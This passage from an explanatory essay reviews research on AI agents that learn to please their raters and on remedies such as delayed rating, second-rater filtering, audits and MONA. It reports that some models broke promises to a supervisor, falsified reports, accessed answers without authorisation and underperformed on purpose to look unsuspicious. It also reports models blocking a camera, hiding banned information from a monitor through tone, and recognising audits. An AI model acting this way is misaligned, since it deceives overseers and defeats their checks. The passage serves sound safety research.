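The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
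|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. The late version already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. When it believed that honesty was rewarded, it nearly stopped breaking promises. The result was similar in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

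Harmless choices of coding style showed the same trend. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. Choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The main result comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The grader was also an automated scorer, not a person, so the study doesn't show how strongly a model would follow one rater's moral judgements.

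The same paper collects signs of similar behaviour in newer models. In one case, a Claude Mythos model from Anthropic gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Rating after the consequences are known

One remedy is to delay the rating. If the rater waits until the owner comes home and finds no lunch, the agent will no longer earn +1 for saying "I tidied up the table." *RLHS* (2025) tests a quicker version, in which evaluators rate a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulation of what happens next. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced more useful advice than training on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied.

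Delaying the rating works only if the rater learns of the consequences. A user will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist, but she may never learn that the chatbot talked her out of a trip to hide a failed booking. Rating by consequences also gives the agent a reason to influence those consequences or what the rater sees of them.

### Bringing in other raters

Another person may notice what the user misses, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did. Williams and colleagues tested this idea by having a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the chatbot's training data. In one version, it scored the conversations for harm on a five-point scale and removed those that scored above 2.

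Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked well in every setting. In the therapist setting, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead asked users whether they really wanted to travel. The filter had access to the error messages and instructions to treat hiding them as deception, but it still missed many of these subtler attempts.

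A second rater helps most when she sees evidence that the first does not. If both read only the agent's report, a report that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

### Auditing behaviour that nobody rated

Audits look at what the agent does when it isn't collecting ratings, but standard tests can miss that it has learned to please the rater. Williams and colleagues found that their harmful chatbots scored about the same as the original model on most tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users in training were susceptible, the scores showed no difference. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm. These tests didn't include the kind of user the chatbot had learned to exploit, so auditors need to check conversations like those in training.

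Even then, the agent may recognise that it is being audited. When Højmark and colleagues put the conflict between user and grader into a prompt, some models treated it as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. This was part of the reason the researchers used documents instead of prompts. They had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, and it requires the ability to retrain the model.

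Random audits are simpler for an agent in a text game, because the game keeps a complete record. The designer can pick scenes at random after the agent has finished playing, so the agent can't tell from a scene whether someone will check it. A household agent that works out of sight leaves no such record unless someone installs recording equipment.

### MONA: no reward for setting things up

An agent can also use one act to get a better rating for a later one. Suppose it puts out the kitchen lamp. The rater considers this harmless and rates it 0. In the dark, the game no longer describes the food or whose it is, so when the agent then steals the food, she rates the theft +1. If the agent adds up ratings with a discount factor of 0.9, putting out the lamp is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent learns to do it.

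Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prevent this by training each action only on its own reward plus an overseer's approval:

target for an action = immediate reward + approval

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The earlier move gets no credit for the theft's reward, so the value of putting out the lamp is just the overseer's approval of it, which is 0. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. TAMER likewise ignores later ratings. MONA also requires that the approval not depend on how the action turned out.

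The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a small grid world:

| Task | Ordinary agent | MONA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write code that passes them | Wrote tests that were correct but too easy, then poor code | Got a lower measured score but wrote better code |
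| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hinted at nationality through the tone of the summary | Decided without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, then rejected the English applicant.

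MONA reduces performance somewhat. The MONA agent's loan decisions were only about as good as possible without using nationality, which is a loss one would want here. But the method also rules out good plans that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned it. In 2025 they judged the method unnecessary for existing AI systems and meant it for more capable ones.

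Good approval is also hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats the camera task with approval from a trained model. In the best such run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. These were small trial runs, so more training might close part of the gap.

MONA conflicts with rating after the consequences are known. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, because this led the copy to the rewarded decision. *RLHS* helps when a single answer sounds better than it is, while MONA helps when an agent spreads its cheating over several steps. A designer could get some of both benefits by letting raters practise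 on other agents' playthroughs, with the consequences shown, and then having them rate the new agent's acts without seeing the results.

MONA doesn't stop the agent from stealing in a room that is already dark, or from calling a theft "tidying up", because each earns a good rating in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the same reason why MONA can't solve sycophancy.

### When the agent describes its own acts

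Misleading reports matter more for moral ratings than for most ratings of skill. A Tetris trainer can see whether a line has cleared, whatever the agent writes about it. But whether taking food is theft depends on who owns it, whether they agreed and what the agent knew, and the result may not show any of this. When no one observes the agent's work, its own report may be the rater's only evidence of these facts, and training on her ratings also shapes what the agent reports.

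The most direct remedy is to get the evidence from a source other than the agent. The rater could see the raw list of commands, the game's text and the contents of the inventory before she reads any explanation. Outside a game, a designer could use logs that the agent can't edit and ask the people it affected, such as the owner of the kitchen, who knows whether she gave her lunch away.

A designer can also measure how much the agent gains from its wording. One group of raters judges a set of acts from the agent's reports, and another judges the same acts from the full record. If the average rating is +0.5 from the reports and −0.8 from the records, the reports raise the ratings by 1.3 points on a five-point scale. If this gap widens during training, the agent is learning to write more flattering reports, even if its average rating is rising.
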